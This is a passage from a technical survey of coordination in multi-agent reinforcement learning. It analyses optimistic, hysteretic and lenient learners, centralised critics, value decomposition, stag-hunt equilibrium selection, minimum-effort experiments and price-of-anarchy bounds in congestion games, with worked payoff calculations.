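If the estimates start low enough, each one becomes the best result its action has produced. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates become 11, 7 and 5 and the column agent's 11, 7 and 6, so both choose action 1. Zhao and colleagues report that Lauer and Riedmiller proved convergence to the best joint policy in deterministic environments. The penalty game needs one more rule, because actions 1 and 3 both reach an estimate of 10, and the agents receive k if one chooses action 1 and the other chooses action 3. Each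 agent can keep the action it was playing when it first received 10. Both agents first received 10 in the same round, so the actions they keep will earn 10 again.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, is less extreme. It uses a learning rate α when an outcome is better than the estimate and a smaller rate β when it is worse. With small rates, the estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance. For the row agent's action 1 against a random partner, with β a tenth of α, the balance is 11 − Q = 0.1 × [(Q + 30) + Q], which gives Q = 6.67. The same calculation for the other actions and for other ratios gives these estimates:

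| β/α | Row agent: actions 1, 2, 3 | Column agent: actions 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | −6.33, −5.67, 1.67 | −6.33, −7.67, 3.67 |
| 0.5 | −1.60, −0.80, 2.50 | −1.60, −3.20, 4.40 |
| 0.1 | 6.67, 4.76, 4.17 | 6.67, 3.33, 5.42 |
| 0 (distributed Q-learning) | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 7, 6 |

Both agents rank action 1 highest when β is less than one seventh of α, so halving the weight of bad outcomes is not nearly enough.

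Lenient learners become less optimistic with experience. A lenient learner ignores an outcome worse than it expected with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant and T is a temperature that falls each time the agent tries that action in that situation. With K = 1, it ignores 95% of these outcomes at T = 3 and about 10% at T = 0.1. On average, this has the same effect as hysteretic learning with β/α = e^(−KT). The agent begins close to distributed Q-learning and ends up averaging all outcomes. By then, its partner should have stopped choosing at random.

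Policy-gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, so they need a different fix. They make an action more likely when its advantage, the outcome minus the agents' current average, is positive, and less likely when it is negative. Zhao and colleagues set negative advantages to zero, so a payoff of −30 no longer makes action 1 less likely. They added this change to MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic. In the climbing game, the modified method earned the full 275, while ordinary MAPPO earned 175. In the penalty game, the modified method earned 250 at every k, while ordinary MAPPO earned 50 when k was −25 or lower.

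A single update does not fully explain this success. When both agents choose at random, their average payoff is −3.44. After clipping, the row agent's average advantages for actions 1, 2 and 3 are 5.96, 6.63 and 5.11, so action 1 has moved only from last place to second. Zhao and colleagues prove only that agents stay at an optimal policy once they reach it, and the evidence that they do reach it is experimental. Across 19 tasks, including simulated robot control and a cooking game, their method beat strong alternatives on 13 and matched them on the rest. It learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks, which they attribute to the information it discards.

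### When a lucky reward looks like coordination

Optimistic learners attribute bad outcomes to their partner's actions, but in a noisy environment the cause may be chance. Palmer and colleagues discuss a version of the climbing game in which both agents playing 2 yields a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but a learner that remembers only the best outcome values action 2 at 14 and action 1 at 11. Two such learners both keep choosing 2 and receive an average reward of 7.

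Hysteretic learning can handle this version only if the ratio β/α is neither too high nor too low. Against a random partner, the row agent overvalues action 2 when the ratio is below about 0.07, and the column agent avoids action 1 when it is above 0.14. A designer would have to know the payoffs to find this range. Even within the range, agents that have already settled on action 2 will tend to stay there. With a ratio of 0.1, they would value it at 14/1.1 = 12.7, which is more than the 11 they would get from the best joint action.

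Palmer and colleagues built a larger version of the problem, in which two firefighters on a grid each collect a piece of equipment and then put out a fire together. Two explosive devices work best, followed by two extinguishers and then two fire blankets, but combining an explosive with an extinguisher brings the heaviest penalty. With fixed rewards, hysteretic learners with β at half of α learned to favour the explosives, while those with β at 0.9 of α came to favour the blankets. A β of half α was low enough here because the penalty was much smaller relative to the best payoff than in the original game. With random rewards, the learners with the lower β, which are more optimistic, more often favoured inferior equipment.

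Lenient learners coped better with random rewards, but struggled when every reward was random and the agents chose their equipment in separate rooms. They had further trouble when ten wandering civilians blocked the paths. Palmer and colleagues describe a dilemma in how fast to lower the temperature. If it falls slowly, the agents are still ignoring bad outcomes after 10,000 episodes, but if it falls quickly, a spell of miscoordination can lower the estimated value of the best action before the agents recover.

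To remedy this, Palmer and colleagues keep a range of acceptable rewards for each type of equipment and discard any episode whose reward falls below it. Agents trained this way mostly converged on the explosives, even when rewards were random and civilians were present. The researchers had to tell the program which choice each episode represented, and the method needs the penalty for miscoordination to be lower than any reward from coordinated play.

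Letting the agents see each other's choices also helped. The less optimistic hysteretic learners, with β at 0.7 or 0.9 times α, often found the best policy when they could see which equipment their partner picked up, but did so in only two runs when they could not. An agent that sees its partner holding an explosive doesn't have to guess what its partner chose. In some settings, though, lenient learners found the best policy in more runs when they could not see their partner's choice.

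Optimism also worsens Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate values. The maximum in the update tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high by chance, and a learner that resists lowering its estimates keeps those errors. When Zhao and colleagues tested hysteretic deep Q-learning on two tasks from the cooking game Overcooked, the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst performance. They argue that their policy-gradient version avoids this problem because it evaluates the outcomes of the current policy. That version would still count a lucky reward of 14 and ignore the 0 that follows, and they leave random rewards to future work.

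### Training together and acting alone

Developers often train agents together even when the agents will later act alone. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training program can use every agent's observations and actions, but each finished policy relies only on what its own agent observes. A centralised critic can learn the whole climbing table, including the payoff of 11. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) show in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* why this does not help here, although many researchers expected it to improve coordination.

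A policy-gradient update changes the probability of an action in proportion to the value the critic assigns to it. For action 1 against a random partner, an independent critic assigns the average, −6.33. A centralised critic assigns 11, −30 or 0, depending on what the partner did. Because the partner draws its action from its own policy, the centralised values also average −6.33 over many updates. Lyu and colleagues prove that both kinds of critic give the same expected gradient if they use the agents' histories and have learned the correct values, and Amato also notes this equivalence. In 50 runs of the climbing game with each kind of critic, the agents settled on action 3 and earned 5, while a single controller choosing both actions always found the joint action worth 11.

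Individual updates are also noisier with the centralised critic. Its value for action 1 has a standard deviation of 17.3 when the partner plays at random, while the independent critic's value does not vary. Lyu and colleagues prove that centralising a history-based critic can never reduce gradient variance. They accept that the centralised critic may be easier to learn, since each joint action in this game has one fixed payoff.

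Centralised critics can still help elsewhere. In one warehouse task that Papoudakis and colleagues tested, four robots each saw only the nine grid cells around them. PPO scored 49 with a centralised critic and 32 with independent ones. Lyu and colleagues' result assumes perfect critics, so part of the gain may come from learning a useful critic sooner.

Treating the agents as a single decision-maker solves the climbing game, because a planner can compare the nine joint actions and assign each agent its part. Garrido-Merchán warns that this gives the right optimal value but does not determine which of several equally good joint actions each agent will choose. In the penalty game, two agents could each calculate correctly that the best payoff is 10, yet choose clashing actions and receive k.

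### Splitting the team's value into parts

Value decomposition is meant to avoid a full joint table, which soon becomes too large as a team grows. Each agent has its own estimate for each of its actions, and training adjusts all these estimates together until their combination predicts the shared reward. The agents can then act separately if the joint action with the highest combined value is the one in which every agent takes its own highest-valued action. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the individual-global-max condition. Value decomposition networks (VDN) satisfy it by adding the individual estimates.

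A sum cannot express that an action is good only in combination with a particular partner action. In the game below, the true payoffs stand outside the brackets. Inside them are the values of the sum that best fits random play, in the sense of the smallest average squared error:

| | Column agent plays 1 | Column agent plays 2 | Column agent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays 1 | 8 (−6.22) | −12 (−4.89) | −12 (−4.89) |
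| Row agent plays 2 | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |
| Row agent plays 3 | −12 (−4.89) | 0 (−3.56) | 0 (−3.56) |

Each fitted value is the row average plus the column average minus the average of the whole table. For the top-left cell, which is the best joint action, that is −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22. This is the lowest fitted value in the table, so the agents select one of the four cells worth 0.

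Apart from a constant, each agent's share of this sum is the average an independent learner would have found. Additive decomposition therefore suffers from the same relative overgeneralisation when it learns from random play. In the climbing game, the best-fitting sum gives −9.22 for the joint action worth 11 and 8.78 for the one worth 5. In the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, VDN averaged 175 on this game.

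One way to enrich the sum is to add terms for pairs or triples of agents. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues tried this with a six-agent climbing game in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The team receives 6 if all six agents choose action 1, nothing if only some do, and 3 if none do. If the other five agents act randomly, action 1 has an expected reward of 6 × (1/3)⁵ = 0.02, compared with 3 × (2/3)⁵ = 0.40 for either of the other two actions. The networks trained on 100,000 random joint actions, in which the best of the 729 possible joint actions would appear about 137 times.

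Only a sum over all 15 pairs of agents ranked the best joint action correctly. A sum over all 20 triples gave that action a large negative value. Triples can express everything that pairs can, so the failure must come from training and not from what the sum can represent. Castellini and colleagues suggest that the networks reduced their total error by getting one rare joint action badly wrong. A single network with a separate output for every joint action also failed to learn the game in the training time available.

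QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network whose output never falls when any agent's individual estimate rises. This allows more complicated combinations, but an agent's preferred action still cannot depend on its partner's action. In the table above, the row agent should prefer action 1 when its partner plays 1 and avoid it otherwise, so no combination of this kind can reproduce the payoffs. QMIX also averaged 175 in the climbing game.

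Later methods change the fit or the form of the combination. Weighted QMIX gives joint actions with high values more influence during training. In the additive fit, if every cell except the one worth 8 counts half as much, the fitted value of the best joint action becomes −1.14, against −4.57 for the cells worth 0. These values are still wrong, but the agents now choose the best joint action, as they would with any weight below three quarters. Zhao and colleagues class this weighting as another form of optimism, so lucky rewards could mislead Weighted QMIX too. QTRAN treats the decomposition as a constrained optimisation problem, and QPLEX uses a more flexible network that still satisfies the individual-global-max condition.

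Even with a flexible decomposition, Q-learning tends to overestimate values, and larger teams make this worse because the maximum is taken over more joint actions. Li and colleagues show that the bias is at most σ√(2N ln m) for N agents with m actions each, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates. With three actions each, the bound is 2.1σ for two agents and 4.7σ for ten. Their method, QSIM, replaces the value of the best next joint action with a weighted average that includes joint actions in which one agent deviates from the best one.

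That correction has the opposite effect to optimism. If the next state were a climbing game and all the weights were equal, the average would include the −30s, and the state's estimated value would be −6.33 instead of 11. QSIM limits this by giving more weight to deviations whose effects resemble those of the preferred action. On a StarCraft task in which eight units fight nine, it raised QMIX's median win rate from 69% to 97%, but this does not show that it would find the best joint action in a game where one agent's deviation reduces the reward so much.

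## How risk and noise decide between a good and a bad equilibrium

An agent that knows every payoff can still miss the best equilibrium if it is not sure enough of its partner. The stag hunt shows how sure it has to be. In the version used from here on, a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

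If B hunts stag with probability p, A expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is worth choosing only when p is above 3/4. The probability required of each hunter rises quickly with the number of hunters. Suppose ten agents must all hunt stag to succeed, and each does so with probability q, independently of the rest. The other nine all hunt stag with probability q⁹, which exceeds 3/4 only if q is above about 96.9%.

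Exploration uses up this margin. If two agents have settled on stag, each can act at random on up to half of all steps before hare becomes the better choice, because a random action is still stag half the time. With ten agents, the limit is only about 6% of steps.

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two reasons for expecting one equilibrium over another. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent a higher payoff than the alternative, as joint stag hunting does here. Risk dominance depends on what an agent loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A hunter who switches to hare while the partner keeps hunting stag loses 1, and a hunter who switches to stag while the partner keeps hunting hare loses 3. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two agents' losses, which is hare, with 3 × 3 = 9 against 1 × 1 = 1 for stag.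 In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is also the one with the higher average payoff against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Here stag averages 2 and hare yields 3.

A learner that meets a randomly acting partner therefore undervalues hunting stag, which is another case of relative overgeneralisation. But the stag hunt is not a common-interest game, because an agent that hunts hare alone gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. If both agents always received the same payoff, the better of two such equilibria would also be risk-dominant, since each agent would lose more by leaving it. With only two actions, the better equilibrium can fail to be risk-dominant only if an agent can protect itself without protecting its partner.

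### Rare mistakes in the long run

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful actions spread but random "mutations" continue. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, had players drawn from a large population choose the best response to a sample of past play, with occasional mistakes. In both models, as mutations or mistakes become rarer, a population playing a game like the stag hunt spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. An equilibrium is called stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there stays positive as the mistake rate goes to zero.

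The reason is that the two equilibria take different numbers of mistakes to upset. Suppose ten agents are paired at random in every round. Each hunts stag if more than three quarters of the ten did so last time, and otherwise hunts hare, but with some small probability it does the opposite by mistake. Three simultaneous mistakes are enough to end stag hunting, because only seven agents then hunt stag. Ending hare hunting takes eight. The group is always in one of two phases, so the waiting times and the long-run shares follow from the binomial distribution:

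| Chance of a mistake | Average wait to leave stag | Average wait to leave hare | Long-run share of rounds in the stag phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 rounds | 13,000 rounds | 1 in 4,100 |
| 5% | 87 rounds | 620 million rounds | 1 in 7 million |
| 1% | 8,800 rounds | 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds | 1 in 26 billion |

Two agents are enough to produce the same effect. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders, and it picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the payoff that action would bring against the partner's current action. A higher λ means fewer mistakes. The long-run distribution can be calculated exactly:

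| λ | Both hunt stag | One of each | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| 1 | 11% | 8% | 81% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 98% |

Garrido-Merchán made the same calculation for the milder game in which a lone stag hunter gets 1. At λ = 2, the pair spends 11.5% of its time hunting stag together, about six times as much as in the harsher game. He concludes that noisy independent learners will reach the better equilibrium only with a deliberate bias such as optimism or leniency, not with more data, a larger network or a better learning rate. For example, a hysteretic learner that gives bad outcomes less than a third of the weight of good ones prefers stag when facing a random partner.

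### Conditions and waiting times

Garrido-Merchán's conclusion holds for learners that keep making mistakes for long enough. A group that starts out hunting stag and errs 1% of the time has an 89% chance of still hunting stag after a thousand rounds. If the agents stop exploring while they are still hunting stag, they keep the good equilibrium indefinitely. Over the life of a real system, the starting point can therefore matter more than risk dominance.

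Larger groups can take far longer to switch. With a hundred agents and a mistake rate of 5%, 25 must err at once to end stag hunting, which happens about once in 55 billion rounds. The wait is short again if agents meet only their neighbours. If the hundred agents form a ring and each responds to what its two neighbours did in the previous round, an agent with one neighbour hunting hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it switches. Two adjacent mistakes then start a run of hare hunting that grows at both ends and, without further mistakes, covers the ring in 49 rounds. At a mistake rate of 5%, such a pair occurs in roughly one round in five.

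The rate of mistakes may also depend on the agents' rewards. Suppose the ten agents experiment on 30% of steps when hunting hare but only 0.1% when hunting stag, as they might if low rewards prompted them to explore. They would then spend more than 99.9% of rounds in the stag phase. Log-linear learning has the opposite effect, because a mistake that lowers the payoff by 1 is more likely than one that lowers it by 3.

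The calculation for ten agents also depends on their erring independently. If they share software and all err in the same rounds, a single shared mistake moves the whole group from stag to hare or back. The group then spends half its time on stag and half on hare, whatever the mistake rate. Correlated errors, which would be dangerous in many systems, help here because they let the agents leave the bad equilibrium together.

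Young notes that in games larger than two-by-two, stochastically stable equilibria can differ from risk-dominant ones. Other economists have modelled players who can move between towns, and found that play can settle on the efficient convention because players choose whom they meet.

### Complementary actions and equilibria that everyone ranks alike

Economists met the same problem in explaining recessions. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, showed that several theories of unemployment shared one structure. Each agent i chooses a level of effort eᵢ, and its payoff V(eᵢ, e) also depends on the effort e that all the others make. Cooper and John separate two ways in which others' effort can matter:

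- With positive spillovers, V rises when e rises, so an agent benefits when others do more.
- With strategic complementarity, the gain from raising one's own effort rises with e, so an agent's best response is to do more when others do more.

The stag hunt has both. When a partner switches to stag, a stag hunter's payoff rises from 0 to 4, and the gain from choosing stag over hare rises from −3 to +1.

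Complementarity is necessary but not sufficient for several equilibria in which everyone makes the same effort. Let ρ be the amount by which an agent's best response rises when all the others raise their effort by one unit. In Cooper and John's model, effort varies smoothly and best responses change continuously, so two separate equilibria can exist only if ρ is at least 1 at some level of effort. With positive spillovers, an agent that keeps giving its best response earns more as the others do more, so everyone prefers the equilibrium with the highest effort. A group can still be stuck at a lower one because no agent gains by raising its effort alone.

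Complementarity also amplifies small changes around a stable equilibrium, where ρ is below 1. If an improvement to one agent would make it work one unit harder with the others held fixed, total effort rises by 1/(1 − ρ) units once all the agents have adjusted, or five units at ρ = 0.8. A test that relies on the strategic assumption would measure only the first unit, and would understate the effect of a fault by the same factor.

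Being stuck at a low equilibrium differs from the inefficiency that a negative externality causes. Two stag hunters who reach their best joint outcome will stay there, so a convincing announcement might move them to it. An announcement would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would still gain by defecting. Both problems can occur in one system. Cooper and John prove that an equilibrium with spillovers is inefficient in their smooth model, so even the best equilibrium may involve less effort than the agents would choose together.

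One of their examples, taken from John Bryant, has coordination failure without the second problem. Output depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so an agent's best response is to match the others, up to the level at which more effort stops being worthwhile. Every effort level up to that point is an equilibrium if all agents choose it, and the highest is efficient.

### The minimum-effort experiments

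Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a game of this kind on groups of 14 to 16 people. In each of ten rounds, everyone privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and then learned the group's minimum. A player's earnings in dollars were

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number chosen) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any of the seven numbers is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all players prefer the equilibria with higher numbers.

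In the first round, 31% of the players chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1, and the minimum was 1 in every group. The players could see the payoffs and had no conflict over which outcome was best. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the players were uncertain only about what the others would choose.

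A little doubt about the other players is enough to make a high number a poor bet. Raising one's choice by one step costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everybody else chooses at least that high, so it pays on average only if the chance that they all do exceeds one half. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be about 95% likely to choose at least that high. The threshold is 87% in a group of six, 71% in a group of three and 50% in a pair.

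Crawford (1991) observed in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that the standard refinements of Nash equilibrium do not explain the result. Such refinements mostly discard equilibria that an agent could leave without lowering its payoff, but here an agent that deviates alone from any of the seven equilibria loses money. Crawford attributes the pattern to agents adapting while uncertain about others' choices. The group's minimum falls to the level chosen by its most cautious member, and the others learn that their extra effort was wasted.

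Van Huyck and colleagues also tried removing the cost of choosing a high number. Nearly everyone moved to 7, but the minimum fell back to 1 after the cost was restored. A good equilibrium can therefore collapse after a temporary subsidy ends, even though no player gains by being the only one to leave it. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7. People given a new partner each round did much worse, so small group size does not fully explain the fixed pairs' success. A player with a fixed partner can choose a high number now to encourage the partner to do so later.

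In a later experiment, Di Girolamo (2015) compared groups of three and six over ten rounds and found that the smaller groups coordinated more easily, in line with several earlier studies.

Other changes work by giving players better reason to expect effort from one another. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned places in a related game, in which earnings depended on the group's median choice. Anyone who paid a high price would lose money at a poor equilibrium, so the winning bidders could infer from the price that the others also expected a good one. Play moved to the best equilibrium. In another experiment, two groups competed, and only the group with the higher minimum effort received its full earnings. This also raised effort, though it changed incentives as well as beliefs.

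### Learning noise and the "Price of Paranoia"

People in these experiments became cautious because others might be cautious. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learners bring a similar problem on themselves. Each learner's updates and exploration make it less predictable to its partner, which may then give up on cooperation that both had already learned. The price of paranoia is the pair's welfare divided by what the pair would earn by always playing safe. In the stag hunt above, this ratio is at most 8/6, or about 1.33.

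The model is a repeated stag hunt between two agents, with no changing state. The learner sees both actions and its own reward but not its partner's policy, which may vary in each episode within a fixed distance of the usual one. Near the threshold, random variation easily obscures the value of cooperating. If the partner hunts stag 80% of the time, stag is better than hare by 0.2 on average, but its payoff has a standard deviation of 1.6. A learner needs about 64 trials to reduce the standard error of its average payoff to 0.2, the size of that advantage.

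Ganguly and colleagues' formula does not establish their further claim that a learner just above the threshold drifts towards it exponentially, faster if the partner explores more, and then collapses irreversibly to hare. In the formula, the learner approaches the threshold from above but never crosses it, so the collapse would have to come from random fluctuations that the formula leaves out. A single learner that rarely hunts stag can also recover, because its gain from hunting stag depends on how often its partner does, and a partner that kept hunting stag reliably would draw it back.

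Ganguly and colleagues' next result, which is more secure, is that making a learner averse to variable rewards makes cooperation harder to keep. They call this a paradox because a designer might add that aversion to protect the learner from noise. Hare always pays 3, so a penalty for variance falls only on stag. If the learner subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation from each action's average payoff, its partner must hunt stag 79% of the time, instead of 75%, for the learner to choose stag too. They are right about the direction of the shift, but their formula for its size divides by the range of the payoffs one time too many, so the threshold would change if the same payoffs were written in cents instead of dollars.

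Their alternative, RATTL, changes how strongly the learner reacts to its experience. It works in four steps:

1. The learner keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts stag.
2. It computes a trust factor τ = 1/(1 + βp̂(1 − p̂)), where β sets the strength of the correction.
3. After hunting stag, it multiplies its policy update by τ. It leaves updates after hunting hare unchanged.
4. It raises β when welfare falls, and otherwise lets β return towards a chosen value.

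With β = 1 and p̂ = 0.8, τ is 0.86, so the learner reacts 14% less to what happens when it hunts stag. According to the main theorem, this lowers the threshold for cooperation. For the payoffs used here and β = 1, it would fall from 75% to about 70%.

The theorem depends on the baseline, the average reward that the learner subtracts from each outcome before updating. If the baseline is the learner's current expected reward, the threshold stays at 75%, and the trust factor only slows learning. If the baseline is 4, the reward from steady cooperation, the threshold falls to 70%. RATTL uses an average of past rewards, so after a period of success it could tolerate a short disturbance, until the average fell to reflect it. After a run of failures, when the average is below 3, the trust factor raises the threshold and makes cooperation harder to recover.

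In the main experiment, agents were trained with PPO for 3,000 episodes, with and without the correction. With β = 1, the agents hunted stag reliably, and still did so more than 92% of the time after the researchers added more noise to the partner's choices. With β = −1, which amplifies reactions to stag, they hunted hare instead. Agents trained with ordinary PPO hunted stag about 63% of the time.

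The partner in this experiment did not learn. It drew a new random mixture of stag and hare at every step, so the strategic assumption held on average and the mutual disturbance described by the theory could not arise. If the draw favored neither action, the partner hunted stag half the time. With the payoffs that Ganguly and colleagues list for the stag hunt (5 for joint stag, 2 for hare and −5 for stag alone), stag would then average 0 and hare would yield 2. They count continued stag hunting as success, but in this case it would mean that the agent was failing to respond to its partner.

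The appendix contains a second set of results that is hard to reconcile with the first. Agents labelled risk-averse, with β at 1 or 2, fell to about 50% cooperation when 40% of the partner's behaviour was noise. Agents labelled risk-neutral stayed above 90%, although under the theory their cooperation should collapse. Ganguly and colleagues had labelled β = 1 risk-seeking in the main experiment, where it worked best. Their comparison with other games uses only predicted thresholds, with no training. For the stag hunt, they list a threshold of 0.58, but their own formula gives 0.68.

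The small games support the warning about penalising variable rewards, which follows from the payoffs alone. They do not show that learning noise commonly destroys established cooperation, or that RATTL prevents this. Two agents that have settled on stag can keep choosing it despite a great deal of exploration. The danger should be greater in larger teams, because every member has to be reliable. Ganguly and colleagues did not test a larger team or a pair in which both agents learn.

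## Externalities and the price of anarchy

Unlike two stag hunters at their best equilibrium, drivers on a congested road often have a reason to leave the best joint outcome, because each ignores the delay they cause to others. In an example named after the economist Arthur Pigou, two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. The narrow road is never slower, so every driver chooses it and the trip takes everyone an hour.

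If a share x of drivers took the narrow road and the rest took the wide one, the average trip would last x × x + (1 − x) × 1 = 1 − x + x² hours. This average is lowest at x = ½, at ¾ of an hour. Half the drivers would still take an hour and the other half 30 minutes, so nobody's trip would be longer than before. Selfish choice therefore makes the average trip 4/3 as long as it is at the optimum.

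Suppose there are 100 drivers and 99 are already on the narrow road. The last driver needs an hour on either road, but taking the narrow one adds a hundredth of an hour to each of the other 99 trips, or 0.99 hours in total. Treating the other drivers as fixed (the strategic assumption) and the road as unaffected by one more car (the environmental assumption) makes the driver's forecast wrong by only 36 seconds. The loss arises because the driver's own reward leaves out the other 99 trips.

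### Braess's network

A new road can make every trip longer. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) uses the standard example, devised by Dietrich Braess. Drivers choose between two routes. The upper route starts with a narrow link, where the travel time in hours equals the share of drivers using it, and ends with a wide link that always takes an hour. The lower route starts with a wide link and ends with a narrow one. Drivers divide evenly between the routes, so each trip takes ½ + 1 = 1.5 hours.

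The city then opens a crossing that takes no time and leads from the end of the upper narrow link to the start of the lower one. A driver who crosses uses both narrow links and neither wide one. The first driver to try this needs only an hour. But if a share c of the drivers crosses and the rest divide evenly, each narrow link carries a share (1 + c)/2 of the traffic, and the average trip takes 1.5 + c²/2 hours. The average is 1.625 hours when half the drivers cross and 2 hours when all of them do. If all of them cross, a driver who returned to either old route would also need 2 hours.

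As in the prisoner's dilemma, better optimisation by each driver does not help. Crossing is never the slower choice, whatever the others do, because it replaces a wide link that takes an hour with a narrow link that takes at most an hour. Imperfect learners can do better. When Carissimo and colleagues ran 100 Q-learners on this network, trips averaged well below two hours. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) cites observations of Braess's effect in New York, Boston and Seoul.

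### Bounds on the loss

Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou asked in 1999 how much selfish choice can raise total cost in general. The measure that grew out of their work, the price of anarchy, is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. If each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and every road's cost is ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road and a and b are zero or positive, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on any network. Pigou's two-road example reaches this bound.

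Losses can be larger when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If Pigou's narrow road takes x⁴ hours, everyone still chooses it and needs an hour, while the best division of drivers would average 0.465 hours, a ratio of 2.15. This contradicts the claim by Carissimo and colleagues that the ratio never exceeds 2 as long as travel times rise with traffic.

When there are only a few agents, each one noticeably affects congestion, and the limit for linear costs rises to 5/2. Three agents are enough to reach it. Each has its own two machines, A and B, and each user of a machine spends as many minutes on it as the machine has users. An agent can use its own two machines or borrow three: the A machines of both other agents and the B machine of the next agent in a fixed circle. If all three agents use their own machines, each spends 2 minutes. If all three borrow, every A machine has two users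 and every B machine has one, so each agent spends 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. If one agent switched back to its own machines, it would share A with two borrowers and B with one, and would still spend 3 + 2 = 5 minutes. No agent gains by switching alone, so borrowing is an equilibrium.

Tim Roughgarden's smoothness argument proves the limit of 5/2 and extends it to agents that are still learning. Let C(s) be the total cost of a joint action s, and let s* be the joint action with the lowest total cost.

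1. Consider each agent in turn switching to its part of s* while all the others keep to s. If a resource has x users in s and y in s*, each of those y agents would find at most x + 1 users there, so together they would pay at most y(x + 1).
2. For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². Adding this up over all resources, the lone switchers would pay at most (5/3)C(s*) + (1/3)C(s) in total.
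3. At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so C(s) is no larger than that amount. Rearranging gives C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s*).

The last step holds even without an equilibrium, as long as each agent does at least as well, on average over many rounds, as it would have done by always playing its part of s*. Agents without regret meet this condition. If each of n agents has an average regret of r per round, the average total cost is at most (5/2)C(s*) + (3/2)nr. The group's average cost therefore stays within a known factor of the optimum even if the agents learn independently and their play never settles.

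The guarantee covers the group's total cost and implies little about any one agent's cost. Suppose ten agents all use one of two identical machines, as identical agents might when they flood a job queue. Each has a cost of 10, twice the 5 it would have if the group divided evenly, so the group is within the factor of 5/2. Yet any agent could have had an expected cost of 5.5, whatever the others did, by tossing a coin to choose its machine.

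### Unstable equilibria and restless learners

In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue that such bounds describe learning agents badly. They start with the equilibria that reach the bound of 5/2. In the example with borrowed machines, an agent that goes back to its own machines still has a cost of 5, but each of the other two can then reduce its cost by 2 if it goes back as well. A little exploration is therefore enough to end the bad equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in the standard worst cases, learners that move smoothly towards lower costs almost never end up at the worst equilibrium. Small changes to the costs can make it stable, but only for learners that start very close to it.

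This objection does not apply to the bound of 4/3. Selfish learners tend to reach the bad equilibria in Pigou's and Braess's examples, because the harmful choice is never the slower one.

Piliouras and colleagues also show that the ratio depends on which cost formulas the theory admits. Suppose a machine takes one second for its first task and two more for each further task, because it has to cool down in between. With x tasks it takes 2x − 1 seconds, which is positive for any real workload. The classical theorem excludes this machine because b is −1. Once such costs are allowed, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two agents and two actions each. The following table gives the costs in one of their games:

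| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A picks 1 | 101, 101 | 100, 100 |
| A picks 2 | 1, 1 | 101, 101 |

Each agent's cost is 100 at one equilibrium and 1 at the other, a ratio of 100, and replacing the 100 with a larger number would raise the ratio further. Adding 1,000 to every cost reduces the ratio to about 1.1 without changing either agent's reasons for choosing an action. The price of anarchy is therefore meaningful only if zero cost has a real meaning, as it does for travel time. The outcome also depends on where the learners start. For this family of games, Piliouras and colleagues calculate that learners starting from random policies incur at most twice the optimal cost on average.

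Their results on learning speed matter more in practice. Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on each is proportional to the share of drivers using it. The drivers adjust their choices by multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate. Let a be approximately the learning rate multiplied by the travel time on a road that carries all the traffic. If a is below 4, the drivers settle into an even split, which is optimal. At a = 6, 93% of them take one road one day and 93% take the other the next, and their average travel time is 74% above the optimum. Doubling the number of cars doubles a, so a routing program that is stable at a = 3 would start to swing this way.

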